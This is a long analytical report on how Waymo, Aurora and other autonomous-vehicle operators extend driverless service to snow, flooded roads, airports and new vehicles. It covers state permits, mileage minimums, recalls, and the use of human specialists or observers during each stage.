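A specialist behind the wheel can recognise a half-buried stop sign or follow the tracks other drivers have made, but she can't make the tyres grip. On the icy road above, the car covers 37 feet in the second she takes to react and another 209 feet while braking, so she would have to notice an obstacle about 246 feet away to stop in time. The most useful thing she can do on ice is notice early that the car is going too fast.

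### Waymo's winter tests

Waymo has tested in the cold since 2012, when it was still a Google project and drove modified Lexus cars on public roads around Lake Tahoe, according to Fortune (2017). It returned there with Chrysler Pacifica minivans in March 2017 and began winter tests in Michigan that autumn, with a safety driver behind the wheel. Waymo wrote that one aim in Michigan was to teach the cars to handle skids on icy, unploughed roads. It later expanded testing to Upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula and did more driving in the Sierra Nevada.

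After 13 years of this work, Waymo had still "not yet validated" its system for driverless operation in falling or standing snow. David Margines, a director of product management at the company, told Boston city councillors this in July 2025, Smart Cities Dive reported.

Waymo chose warm cities for its early services, so it had little commercial reason to hurry with snow. It also had little data on winter driving. Chen told Hawkins that snow often makes up less than 5% of the company's driving data, and rarer winter conditions a fraction of 1%. The 13-year wait therefore doesn't show that snow takes that long to master.

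In its October 2025 post, Waymo set out a method with four steps:

1. Define the range of conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout and from well-ploughed roads to slush.
2. Build one system that can adapt to all of them, instead of a special version for snowy cities.
3. Validate it on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation.
4. Expand the service, with guidelines on when the cars will run in local conditions.

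The last step matters most to passengers. By Waymo's own method, opening in a snowy city and driving there in snow are separate decisions.

Waymo also reported driving "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, which is very little for a company whose fleet covers 100,000 miles in about four hours. Suppose the total was 50,000 miles, with no dangerous mistakes. A system that averaged one every 17,000 miles would still have about a 5% chance of matching that record. So few miles can't show that a car is safe enough to carry passengers through a winter with nobody behind the wheel.

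Those miles are more useful than ordinary ones, though, because the test crews sought out bad weather. Waymo can also make a car lose traction on a closed course many times in a day, and it can simulate events as rare as the heavy snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025. The simulation has to reproduce how each kind of snow affects the tyres and the sensors. Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at Charles River Analytics, told Smart Cities Dive that Waymo still had to learn the physics of how a car responds in different kinds of snow. He also thought the company should collect "four seasons of data in the Northeast" before it carried paying riders there.

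### Light snow and severe winters

Chen said the fifth generation of Waymo's system could handle cold weather and light snow, and that Waymo was engineering and testing the sixth for severe winters. The company's winter equipment includes small wipers for the roof lidar and stronger heaters to defrost the sensors.

Chen's remark about light snow came three months after Margines said that Waymo had not validated driverless operation in snow. Both can be right if Chen was describing what the system could do and Margines was describing what the company had approved it to do without a driver. Having the sixth-generation equipment doesn't mean a car is approved for snow either. Waymo was still validating that equipment for snow and ice when it began driving in Minneapolis in November 2025.

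Waymo seems to have moved the limit since then. Its August 2026 filing in California excludes driverless operation only where snow or ice has built up widely on the road, so flurries that melt on the asphalt are within the domain. The filing covers only California, so the limit may be different in Denver.

### Denver's dry winter

Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, gets less than five, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. Melted snow also refreezes at night and makes Denver's roads slick, and hail could damage the cars' roof sensors. Waymo brought both generations of its cars to Denver in September 2025, with people behind the wheel. The Denver Gazette's *Waymo's driverless cars will face big test in Denver* (2025) reported that the newer generation had been trained for harsher weather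 but still needed validation.

Denver had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century, so Waymo's cars there, about a dozen by March, had driven in hardly any snow. Waymo still opened in Denver, but later than the "early in 2026" date it had first planned.

| Date | What happened in Denver |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Cars arrive, with people behind the wheel |
| Winter 2025–26 | Testing continues through an unusually dry season |
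| 8 July 2026 | Waymo announces driverless operation, for employees first |
| By 21 August 2026 | Employees have been riding for more than a month, and some cars drive empty |
| 1 September 2026 | Selected members of the public begin driverless rides |

Metzger (2026) reported in *No-mo drivers* on 8 July that driverless rides would start within weeks. Chuang rode in an Ojai in August (*Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*, 2026), and Prentzel reported the public opening across 60 square miles of the city. The driverless trial for employees therefore took place entirely in summer and provided no evidence about driving in Denver's snow without a specialist, though it may have taught Waymo a lot about the city's streets.

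Waymo says its cars learned about snow elsewhere. The company told Fish, in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, that what one vehicle learns, whether in Minneapolis snowstorms or record cold in Florida, "benefits the entire fleet". It also cited lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast that winter, and released footage of its cars on snowy roads in several cities, including Denver.

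This is a good argument about the snow itself. Ice at a given temperature is as slippery in Detroit as in Denver, and slush covers a camera the same way in both cities. A company that insisted on a hard winter in every city could wait years if the winters were mild.

It is less convincing for how each city handles snow, because ploughing, road closures and the places where snow piles up all vary. Waymo told PhillyVoice that it was learning "how each city responds to snow", and was still working out where to pick people up around snowbanks and when to charge cars in freezing temperatures. The footage is weak evidence for either purpose, since a company chooses which clips to release. The Philadelphia clip shows a lightly dusted street that a plough had just cleared.

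The crash comparison Waymo published in June 2026 doesn't help either, because it covers driving only up to March, before the company's driverless cars were running in Denver.

### Driverless, supervised or paused

When Waymo opened in Denver, it did not say whether its cars would drive in snow, TNW reported. In early December 2026, it was still unclear whether a Denver passenger on a snowy morning would get a driverless car, a car with a specialist, or no car.

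A pause seems most likely when snow settles on the roads. Ethan Teicher, a Waymo spokesman, told Smart Cities Dive in 2025 that the company would pause if the weather was beyond what its technology could handle. Its California filing sets the same limit. Driverless service is plausible in light snow that melts on the road, given the Ojai's equipment and the winter of testing elsewhere. Waymo could also send specialists to test in heavier snow while customer rides are paused, as it did on freeways after the November ban.

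In other cold cities, Waymo kept people behind the wheel before its public launch. It did so in Minneapolis and Philadelphia during the winter of 2025–26, and in New York, where state law required a driver. Snow driving in those cities is therefore evidence about supervised operation, even when the system was steering.

Pauses may be a reasonable long-term policy in a city where snow seldom stays long on the roads. Waymo would lose about 4% of its operating days if it had to stop for 15 days a year, but about 21% if it had to stop for 75, and passengers would then need another way to get around for much of the winter. Chen told Hawkins that Waymo wanted a service people could use "not just eight or nine or ten months out of the year", which is a good commercial reason to keep testing in snow even if pausing is safe.

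Any driverless system would still have to pause at times, since some weather should keep every driver off the road, as Waymo acknowledged to the Star Tribune. The threshold for pausing depends on the city, because a light snowfall that stops traffic in one may barely slow it in another.

### A limit that moves during a trip

A driverless taxi's map shows where the freeways are, so the car can plan a route around them before a trip starts. It can't reliably plan around snow, because snow can arrive during the trip. If Denver's service area were square, it would be nearly 8 miles wide. A band of snow moving at 30 miles per hour would cover it in about 15 minutes, so a passenger who got in under a clear sky could easily be in snow before reaching her destination.

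Forecasts help, but they are often too coarse to show conditions on a particular street. The Denver Gazette reports that the weather station at Denver's airport is far out on the plains, and a Waymo downtown may be in quite different weather. The cars can provide some of the missing detail because each one measures conditions where it is and shares the data with the fleet.

If the weather becomes too bad, the car has to stop somewhere safe. TNW reports that Waymo compares this to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass. The comparison works when there is somewhere to shelter, but a car stopped in a lane on an icy road is a hazard to the drivers behind it, who may need seven times their usual braking distance, based on the figures above.

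A storm can also put a whole city's fleet outside its operating domain within minutes, whereas a car that can't cope with an unusual junction causes one local problem. In 2023, several Waymos pulled over in heavy San Francisco fog and impeded traffic, although each stop may have been sensible for the individual car.

If the company needs 30 minutes to finish current trips and bring the cars in, it must stop accepting passengers at least 30 minutes before the road becomes unsafe. Since forecasts can be wrong, it will sometimes pause service for a storm that doesn't arrive.

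### The flooded-road recall

Waymo discovered a problem with flooded roads after launch. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's recall filing with NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. WGAU's *Driverless Waymo rolls through Denver farmers market* (2026) very probably describes the same car when it mentions an unoccupied Waymo that was swept into a waterway, which led the company to pause service in San Antonio.

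The car recognised the danger but made the wrong decision about it, so better sensors alone would not have solved the problem. Waymo said the defect affected faster roads, where its cars might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. It left the space for the cause blank. The system may have given too much weight to the danger of stopping in fast traffic, but outsiders can't tell.

Waymo changed its operating limits the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems across both generations. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, noted that the final remedy was still in development and required an amended report once Waymo had the remedy.

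Narrowing the domain was a quick and sensible response because Waymo could do it without first fixing how its cars handled flooded roads. But Waymo had to predict where water would collect, which is hard in a flash flood, and it has often had to stop service across a whole city instead.

| Date | Where Waymo paused | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | San Francisco | A flash-flood warning |
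| After 20 April 2026 | San Antonio | An empty car swept away |
| May 2026 | Atlanta, Dallas and Houston | Flooding in Atlanta and severe weather in Texas |
| 18 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Heavy rain and flooded streets |
| 23 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | A storm forecast |

Waymo paused service in San Francisco on Christmas (Small, 2025, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*), nearly four months before the event that led to the recall, so it already knew that floods could be a reason to stop. It paused service in Atlanta and Texas (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*) about a month after it had narrowed its operating domain.

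On 18 November, Waymo paused service in San Francisco only after several of its cars had caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported the wider suspension that day. The jams show that a car can avoid deep water and still block a road. They don't prove that the April restrictions had failed, since those concerned faster roads and most San Francisco streets have lower limits.

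Five days later, Waymo stopped Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the next storm. It cited forecasts of an atmospheric river, very high tides and official safety advice, according to KJLH's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, a copy of an ABC News story. Pausing early left passengers without rides at the start of a holiday week, but it avoided the need to clear stranded cars from flooded streets.

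### Why floods did not bring specialists back

Waymo did not list specialists as part of its interim flood remedy, probably in part because a flood may last a few hours. Finding trained people for hundreds of cars in one city would take longer than waiting for the water to drain. Snow can affect a northern city for months, so it is worth building up a supervised test programme.

Waymo can send a specialist onto a snowy road at low speed and let the system practise, but it can't responsibly send one into water that might carry the car away. The car in the April incident was empty. Staged tests and simulation are better ways to check whether the system will stop for deep water.

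A specialist could still help Waymo study shallower water, where the car has to decide whether a street is passable. If it stopped for every large puddle, it would be useless in a rainy city, but if it drove through them all, it would eventually enter deep water. Waymo could use supervised driving in ordinary rain to measure how often the car stops unnecessarily. It would learn much less about how often the car would drive into water that is too deep, because a careful specialist would brake first.

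## Airports and permits: when others must approve the change

A driverless taxi can be barred from an airport even in good weather and when the airport's roads are no harder to drive than the streets outside. The airport controls its terminal roads and kerbs, so the company needs its permission as well as the state's. The case for bringing specialists back at airports depends on how much of the difficulty is in driving rather than in getting permission.

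### What is different about the driving

Most airport driving is similar to driving elsewhere. Waymo's California operating domain already includes city streets and freeways, and a terminal road is much like a busy street.

Airports have a different mix of situations, though. At a terminal kerb, cars constantly pull in and out, and people with luggage step out between them. The roads split by terminal and by level, so a car in the wrong lane may have to go round the whole loop again. Airports close lanes and move pickup points, and their staff often direct traffic by hand. Many airports are also next to a freeway, which may be the only fast way in.

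In the formula for overall risk given earlier, an airport therefore mainly changes the share of miles driven in each situation, but this can still affect the risk a great deal. For example, a fault with hand signals led to a recall in November 2026. If people directing traffic by hand affected 0.1% of a car's miles in the city and 2% at an airport, a fault like that would cause 20 times as many failures per mile at the airport, with the same software.

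Short stops can also overfill a kerb. The average number of cars there is the number arriving per minute multiplied by the minutes each one stays. If one robotaxi arrives every minute and stays for two, the kerb will hold two on average. If each stays for six minutes because passengers take that long to find their car, the average rises to six. With room for four cars and random arrivals, the robotaxis would overflow the space about 5% of the time in the first case and about 71% in the second.

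Moving the pickup point to a quieter place helps more than having a specialist, who could drive away a car that has waited too long but can't make the passenger arrive sooner. Two of the three airports below started with pickups in a quieter place.

### Phoenix, San José and San Francisco

Waymo's public service at Phoenix Sky Harbor began in December 2022 at a station on the airport's train line, away from the terminals, and passengers took the train for the last part of the trip. The cars reached the terminals later. Starting at the station kept the cars out of the most crowded part of the airport without putting anyone back behind the wheel for the public rides.

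Waymo served the terminal kerb at San José's airport from the start of its public service there in November 2025. It launched freeway rides in the Bay Area at the same time, so some passengers gained both airport and freeway trips.

San Francisco International Airport went furthest in writing the stages down. It first gave Waymo a permit to map its roads in March 2025. The City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Takes Key Step Toward Launching Waymo at SFO* sets out the three phases of the pilot permit that followed in September:

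1. The system drives with a trained specialist behind the wheel.
2. The cars run without a driver and carry Waymo employees and designated airport staff.
3. Paying customers ride.

Because airport staff could ride in the second phase, the airport could observe the service without depending on Waymo's reports. The permit also required Waymo to report data.

The last phase began on 29 January 2026, about four and a half months after Waymo announced the permit. According to San Francisco International Airport's *Waymo Approved to Begin Passenger Service at SFO* (2026), only select passengers could ride at first, and the cars stopped at the Rental Car Center, a train ride from the terminals. In September, Waymo had expected to start at the Kiss & Fly area, which is also a train ride away.

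| | Phoenix | San José | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public rides | December 2022 | November 2025 | 29 January 2026 |
| Where the cars stopped | A train station away from the terminals | The terminal kerb | The Rental Car Center |
| Who rode first without a driver | Unclear | Unclear | Waymo employees and airport staff |
| Specialist aboard on public rides | No | No | No |
| Specialist aboard in an earlier stage | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
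| Who required that stage | Unclear | Unclear | The airport, in its permit |

Even in San Francisco, it is unclear whether the airport insisted on the stages or turned Waymo's own plan into a condition. The stages follow the order that Waymo normally uses when it enters a new city, and Waymo said it would prepare its airport operations "in phases". But once the stages were in the permit, Waymo couldn't skip one just because its tests were going well.

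The airport also had concerns that test driving could not settle. When the city announced the mapping permit, the Teamsters leader Peter Finn thanked the airport's director for considering "the impact on safety, jobs, and the community", according to the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Gives Waymo Green Light to Map Roadways*. The Teamsters represent many people who drive for a living, and their worry about jobs, if anything, grows as the cars get better.

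Adding an airport is therefore mainly a matter of getting permission, though it also involves some new driving. The best evidence is San José, where Waymo could start at the terminal kerb. San Francisco's airport trial also supports this, because its two phases together took less than a third of the 15 months that Waymo's employees spent riding on the area's freeways before the public did. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo was already gaining freeway experience during the airport trial, and an airport has far fewer miles of road to learn.

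Adding San Antonio's airport seems to have involved even fewer formalities. Waymo served it from 14 October 2026, the day it opened its service in the city to everyone.

### Three permissions for one trip

Waymo needs approval from three bodies to take a paying passenger to San Francisco's airport. The DMV decides whether the car may drive itself on the route. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers for money. The airport decides whether the car may pick them up and drop them off on its property.

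The DMV's rules allow for the third, because they state that a permit to test or deploy driverless cars does not replace any other permit a company may need. On ordinary streets, the rules require a company to certify that it has notified local governments in writing of its domain, roads, dates and hours, but it doesn't need their consent. San Francisco could therefore set conditions for Waymo at its airport that the DMV's rules don't let it set on city streets.

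The commission also keeps track of airports. In a letter of 24 September 2025, Waymo (2025) told the commission that San Francisco's airport had authorised it to operate there, and cited a condition of its state certificate. Waymo didn't ask for approval in the letter, so on this point the state relied on the airport's decision.

### Which changes need the DMV's approval

California has separate rules for testing and commercial service, which it calls deployment. The state DMV's deployment rules list almost the same changes as the testing rules described earlier, from new road types to new vehicle models. A company must get approval before it puts any of these changes into service. The fees are small, at $70 for a change to a driverless testing permit and $3,275 for a change to a commercial one.

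The DMV's rules don't require a new application to add an airport if its roads are inside the approved area and of an approved type.

Neither of the DMV's lists includes new sensors, new software or fleet growth, all of which Waymo's internal reviews cover. The rule about vehicle models would apply if Waymo put its old sensors on another car, but not if it put its sixth-generation sensors on the Jaguar I-PACE. Yet a change of sensors can undermine the evidence about perception more than a change of car does.

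The DMV sees more of the reasoning behind a change than the public does. A company applying for a change must submit a comprehensive description of its safety case, and the department may consult outside experts about it.

### How many miles, and with whom

The rules also set minimum mileages. These are the figures for an ordinary car designed to run without a driver:

| Application | Minimum test miles | How the company must drive them |
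|---|---|---|
| First driverless testing permit | 50,000 | With a test driver |
| Change to a driverless testing permit | 25,000 | With a test driver |
| First commercial permit | 50,000 | Under a driverless testing permit |
| Change to a commercial permit | 25,000 | Under either kind of testing permit |

According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a newcomer needs a total of 100,000 miles before it can open a driverless service. Heavy trucks need ten times as many miles at each step, while vehicles that can't exceed 25 miles per hour need only 10,000.

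The last row of the table matters most for a company like Waymo, which already has a commercial service. To add freeways to its commercial permit, such a company could drive all 25,000 miles with specialists and then apply. The mileage rule doesn't require it to run driverless trips for employees in between. The DMV might still ask for them, because it can request more information and has to be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk.

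The company can't easily start with driverless tests on a new type of road, because it first has to change its driverless testing permit, and that takes 25,000 miles with a test driver.

The California DMV's testing rules require companies to drive the 25,000 miles "throughout the operational design domain", but set no minimum for the new part of that domain. In the earlier invented example, a car passes one closed lane every 2,000 freeway miles. A company's cars would pass about 12 closed lanes if they drove all 25,000 miles on freeways, but only about one if they drove a tenth of the miles there. Driving 25,000 miles is enough to expose a system that makes frequent mistakes, but a company could do it and still know almost nothing about how its cars handle lane closures.

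The rules let a truck developer drive up to four fifths of its supervised miles outside California if it reports them properly. Oddly, they make no such allowance for cars, so Waymo's years on Phoenix freeways would not count towards the minimum, though they could still support its safety case. In practice the difference matters little to Waymo, because its minimum is so low.

### When the minimums took effect

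The mileage minimums are recent. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on 28 April 2026, with some provisions applying at once and others over the following months. TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, a notice from the German testing company, gives 28 April as the date the regulations took effect. The regulations set later dates for some duties, such as 1 July for a telephone line that emergency services can reach within 30 seconds, but not for the minimum mileages.

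The minimums can't explain most of the supervised driving described so far, because specialists had left Waymo's freeway cars in California, its Ojai vans and its cars at San Francisco's airport before the minimums existed.

California required approval for such changes before April 2026, and the DMV had to be satisfied with a company's testing. Waymo had good reason to collect supervised miles for its applications, but no rule required it to drive 25,000 of them.

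### The second state approval

The Public Utilities Commission can delay a service even after the DMV has approved the driving. San Diego is an example of how the two approvals relate to the specialist.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | The DMV extends Waymo's permit area to the Mexican border |
| 28 January 2026 | Waymo asks the commission to approve its updated passenger safety plan |
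| 8 July 2026 | Waymo says it will soon remove the specialist in San Diego |
| 14 August 2026 | The commission approves the plan |
| 14 October 2026 | Anyone in San Diego can hail a driverless ride |

When the DMV extended the area, CBS News reported that service in San Diego still depended on the commission. But the commission wasn't the reason specialists stayed in the cars. Aere (2026), in *Driverless rideshare company Waymo to soon begin autonomous rides in San Diego*, reported Waymo's plan to take them out more than a month before the approval arrived. The DMV had approved the area seven and a half months earlier, and for most of that time Waymo seems to have kept them behind the wheel by choice.

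Waymo announced driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas and Tampa at the same time as in San Diego. The four cities are in four states with different laws, so a company decision explains the date much better than four sets of regulators all becoming ready in the same week.

The commission's approval did matter for carrying paying customers. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) described it as the final approval Waymo needed to start service in San Diego.

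The need for approval probably shaped the Ojai's launch too. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), issued 198 days after Waymo applied, covers both the wider area and the new van. Before that approval, Waymo offered free trips to selected riders, as Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) reported on 28 May. The full opening that Washenko reported came five days after the approval.

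Waymo may therefore have had another reason for the free trips besides collecting feedback. The DMV's testing rules let members of the public ride in a test vehicle only if nobody pays, and Waymo was still waiting for the commission to approve its passenger safety plan for the Ojai. Free trips let it carry the public in the meantime. The commission has no authority in Phoenix, where Waymo could presumably have charged sooner. Waymo may have kept Phoenix on California's timetable simply to have a single launch.

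### Arizona

Arizona has rules for driverless cars, though it is sometimes described as having none. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* notes that Arizona and Texas already had rules for testing and deployment when California was still opening its roads to driverless trucks.

Arizona's rules leave more to the operator. A company has to declare to the state that its cars can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the system fails. It also has to explain to the police how to deal with a driverless car. It doesn't have to drive a set number of miles with a specialist, and, unlike a company in California, it doesn't need a second agency to approve its passenger safety plan.

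Waymo's employee-only stage on freeways was longest in Phoenix, where it should have been shortest if permits were the main reason for Waymo's stages. This isn't a clean test of the two legal systems, because Phoenix came first and Waymo had the most to learn there. It does show that Waymo will run a long trial where the law doesn't require one.

A lighter system lets a careful operator match each trial to the difficulty of the change instead of to a number in a regulation. But the state then depends on the operator's judgment, and even the long Phoenix trial didn't prevent the construction-zone failures there.

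### Required and chosen stages

The table sorts the main stages described so far by whether the law or a permit required them.

| Stage | Required or chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-only freeway trips in Phoenix, 2024–25 | Chosen | Arizona required no such stage |
| Employee-only freeway trips in California, 2024–25 | Chosen, from May 2025 at the latest | Both state agencies had approved freeways for commercial service |
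| Specialists on California freeways after the November 2026 order | Required | The DMV barred driverless cars |
| Specialists on freeways in other states after the order | Chosen | The order applied only in California |
| Specialists in the Ojai in California, until early 2026 | Partly required | The DMV had to approve the van, but no minimum mileage applied |
| Free Ojai rides for selected people, May to August 2026 | Probably partly required | Waymo was waiting for the commission, though only in California |
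| Specialists in the IONIQ 5 in California, from July 2026 | Partly required | Only the first 25,000 miles |
| Specialists on snow-covered roads in California | Required | Such roads are outside Waymo's driverless domain |
| Specialists in New York | Required | State law |
| Specialists in San Diego, November 2025 to July 2026 | Apparently chosen | The DMV had already approved the area |
| Specialists, then staff riders, at San Francisco's airport | Required | The airport's permit |

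The date in the second row, 1 May 2025, comes from Waymo's own filing. It is when the commission approved the domain that the DMV had approved in March.

Some of the required stages come from limits that companies propose themselves. A company describes its own domain when it applies, and the DMV then holds it to that description. Waymo proposed the snow limit this way and could ask to remove it when it has the evidence. The law requires a specialist in the car on snowy roads only because Waymo has said that its system isn't ready to drive there alone.

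We can learn more about what Waymo thinks of its own system from the stages it chose than from those it was required to complete. Having a legally required specialist in the car shows only that the company obeys the law. If Waymo chooses to pay for a specialist or turn customers away, it must see some benefit, whether in safety, publicity or service.

Regulators can influence a stage even when they don't require it. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can immediately reduce the size of a company's fleet as well as remove the new part of its service, so a company that opens new service too early risks losing more than the service it added.

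## How other operators handle the same changes

Waymo often chose supervision where no law required it, so the practice could be particular to one cautious company. Aurora, which makes a self-driving system for heavy trucks, is the best comparison because it began driverless service between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, before it added night driving, rain, new routes and a new model of truck. Tesla is a weaker comparison because employees were still supervising its robotaxis when the company first took them onto highways.

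Aurora's trucks carry freight rather than passengers, so the company has no equivalent of employee-only riding. If it still puts someone behind the wheel when it introduces a change, it can't be doing so to reassure passengers.

### New routes

Aurora starts new routes with supervised runs and approves them for driverless operation one at a time, sometimes one direction at a time. In autumn 2025, its trucks were driverless from Fort Worth to El Paso while the company was still validating the trip back, according to the trade site Trucking Dive. Validating each direction separately makes sense because each side of an interstate has its own ramps, merges and roadworks.

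The supervised stage has become shorter. Aurora extended its hauls from El Paso to Phoenix in May 2025 and had approved that stretch for driverless trucks by February 2026, up to nine months later. It then started supervised runs between Dallas and Laredo, a distance of more than 400 miles, and approved the route within six weeks, according to Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Waymo's freeway trials also got shorter from one city to the next.

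In its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora credits the "self-similarity of the U.S. interstate highway system", which is much the same reason Waymo gives. This is convincing for the long middle of a route but less so for the ends, where a truck has to drive through ordinary streets and a customer's yard. Aurora was still using supervision in those places in spring 2026, with people aboard for deliveries to several customers' sites and for tests of weigh stations and truck-stop fuelling.

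Six weeks would be hard to match under California's new rules, which require a heavy-truck company to drive 250,000 supervised miles before it can change a driverless testing permit. Covering that distance in six weeks on a 400-mile route would take about 15 one-way trips a day. The mileage rule hardly affects Waymo, but it could constrain Aurora.

Aurora had ten driverless trucks in December 2025 but cut the number early in 2026, partly to free up trucks to validate new routes under supervision.

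### Night, rain and roadworks

On 30 July, about three months after launch, Aurora (2025) announced driverless night runs between Dallas and Houston. It said its lidar could detect objects more than 450 metres away in the dark, but it didn't say whether a supervised stage came first or how many night miles it had driven.

Aurora took longer to approve driverless operation in rain. When the service started, a truck that detected weather beyond its limits would end its trip and pull over. Bad weather of all kinds constrained driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, which gave Aurora a strong commercial reason to expand the conditions its trucks could drive in. In autumn 2025, FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reported that Aurora was validating driverless operation in rain and heavy wind. By February 2026, Aurora had approved it in rain, fog and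 heavy wind, and in May it was still working on more severe rain. Dividing rain by severity is similar to Waymo's approach to snow.

By the end of January 2026, Aurora's trucks had driven more than 4.5 million commercial miles, and only about 6% of those miles were driverless. Trucks with people at the wheel could have collected rain data while the driverless ones waited, though Aurora doesn't publish how many miles they drove in rain.

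Waymo first halted its freeway service over construction zones in May 2026. That month Aurora, which had been running driverless trucks on highways for a year, was still validating "the full spectrum of complex construction scenarios" for its highway routes. Aurora evidently did not treat permission to drive on a highway as permission to drive through every kind of roadworks on it. It is unknown how its trucks avoided the kinds it had not yet validated.

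### The observer who does not supervise

Aurora launched its driverless trucks with nobody in the driver's seat, although an observer rode in the back on some trips. Less than three weeks later, Aurora moved the observer to the front. PACCAR, which made the trucks and owns Peterbilt and Kenworth, had asked for a person in the driver's seat "because of certain prototype parts", Aurora's chief executive wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025). He said Aurora's safety case, which covered nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, showed that the truck didn't need a person there.

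When Aurora put people back in the driver's seats of its driverless trucks, some reports treated it as a return to supervision. According to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025), the person would "be able to intervene if needed". But an Aurora spokesperson told Heavy Duty Trucking, in *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025), that observers don't operate the truck or intervene while it is driverless, and could just as well sit in any other seat. Their practical job was to help get the truck moving again after it had pulled over.

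If that is right, the observer had the seat of a Waymo specialist but not the job.

But Aurora's account makes PACCAR's request harder to understand. If a prototype steering or brake part failed, an observer who never intervenes couldn't make that less dangerous. The request makes sense as a safety measure only if PACCAR expected the observer to act in an emergency. PACCAR may also have wanted to limit its liability or avoid having its name associated with a truck that had no one in the driver's seat. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) includes a photograph of Aurora's first driverless truck without its Peterbilt logo. PACCAR declined to comment, and Urmson didn't say which parts were involved.

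Both accounts may be partly true. Aurora probably told its observers not to intervene, but an observer who saw the truck heading for a stopped car would very likely brake, unless Aurora had disconnected the pedals. The observer was therefore at most an informal backup that Aurora did not count on in its safety case.

The arrangement lasted until Aurora changed trucks in July 2026. By the end of June, the company had counted nearly 440,000 driverless miles, only a little over 6,000 of them from before the observer moved forward to the driver's seat. Someone probably sat there for nearly all the rest. Those miles are good evidence about the driving if no observer ever touched the controls. They are weaker evidence about how the service would handle a breakdown with nobody aboard, because the observers were there to deal with breakdowns.

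### A new truck, and the same hardware in another

Aurora removed the observer by switching to another manufacturer's truck. It bought International LT tractors and hired the engineering company Roush to fit them with redundant systems and Aurora's second-generation hardware. In February 2026 it was testing the hardware on a track, and by May it was also testing on roads and in the lab. Aurora (2026) says that it closed its safety case for the new truck and hardware before the launch on 22 July.

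Aurora removed the person from the cab with its new model, whereas Waymo brought one back for its new models. But Aurora also tested the truck on the road before launching it without a driver, so the two companies differ less than they seem to. A trained operator was almost certainly behind the wheel for those tests, though Aurora gives no mileage. Since the launch, a roadside assistance specialist may sometimes sit in the back on longer routes to help with problems, not to monitor the truck's driving, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026).

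Volvo's trucks are better evidence about the effect of the base vehicle. They use the same second-generation hardware and have carried freight between Dallas and Houston, Aurora's oldest driverless route. Even so, Volvo doesn't plan to run them without a driver until the first quarter of 2027, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora says Volvo first has to validate the truck's own firmware, the low-level software that controls its parts.

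This comparison separates the vehicle from the sensors better than Waymo's IONIQ 5 does, because Aurora's system was already driverless with this hardware in the International, and that didn't qualify it to drive the Volvo alone. Part of the wait may be due to Volvo's production schedule, since the company plans to build hundreds of these trucks in 2027. But a truck's maker is also responsible for its brakes, steering and firmware, and may want its own proof that they are ready.

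PACCAR still keeps drivers in its autonomous trucks. Its chief executive, Preston Feight, said in July 2026 that it had "no plans to take the driver out at this point in time", according to Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026). But some of its Peterbilt trucks already run with nobody in the cab, using a system from another developer, Kodiak. They run on private roads in the oilfields of Texas and New Mexico, where a failure endangers far fewer people than it would on an interstate.

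Kodiak's plans also separate private roads from highways. It was already running ten driverless trucks for its oilfield customer, Atlas Energy Solutions, when it forecast driverless long-haul service for the second half of 2026, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported. Kodiak was preparing a separate safety case for the highway rather than assuming that its record on private roads would be enough.

### Tesla's move to the driver's seat

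Aurora's observer sat in the driver's seat but, according to the company, had no supervisory role. Tesla's first robotaxis had a supervisor in the front passenger seat and no one in the driver's seat.

When Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025, it used only lower-speed streets, and Tesla employees rode in the front passenger seat. Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear how much control they had. Later accounts, including ArenaEV's *Tesla Robotaxis in Austin get a driver in a legal sidestep*, describe an employee with a finger over a switch that could stop the car.

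Tesla added highways to its service on 1 September 2025 and said that safety monitors would sit in the driver's seat only on trips that included a highway. Tesla was strengthening supervision rather than bringing it back, because the service was not yet driverless. The change makes sense because a monitor with a steering wheel can guide the car to the shoulder instead of stopping it in front of fast traffic.

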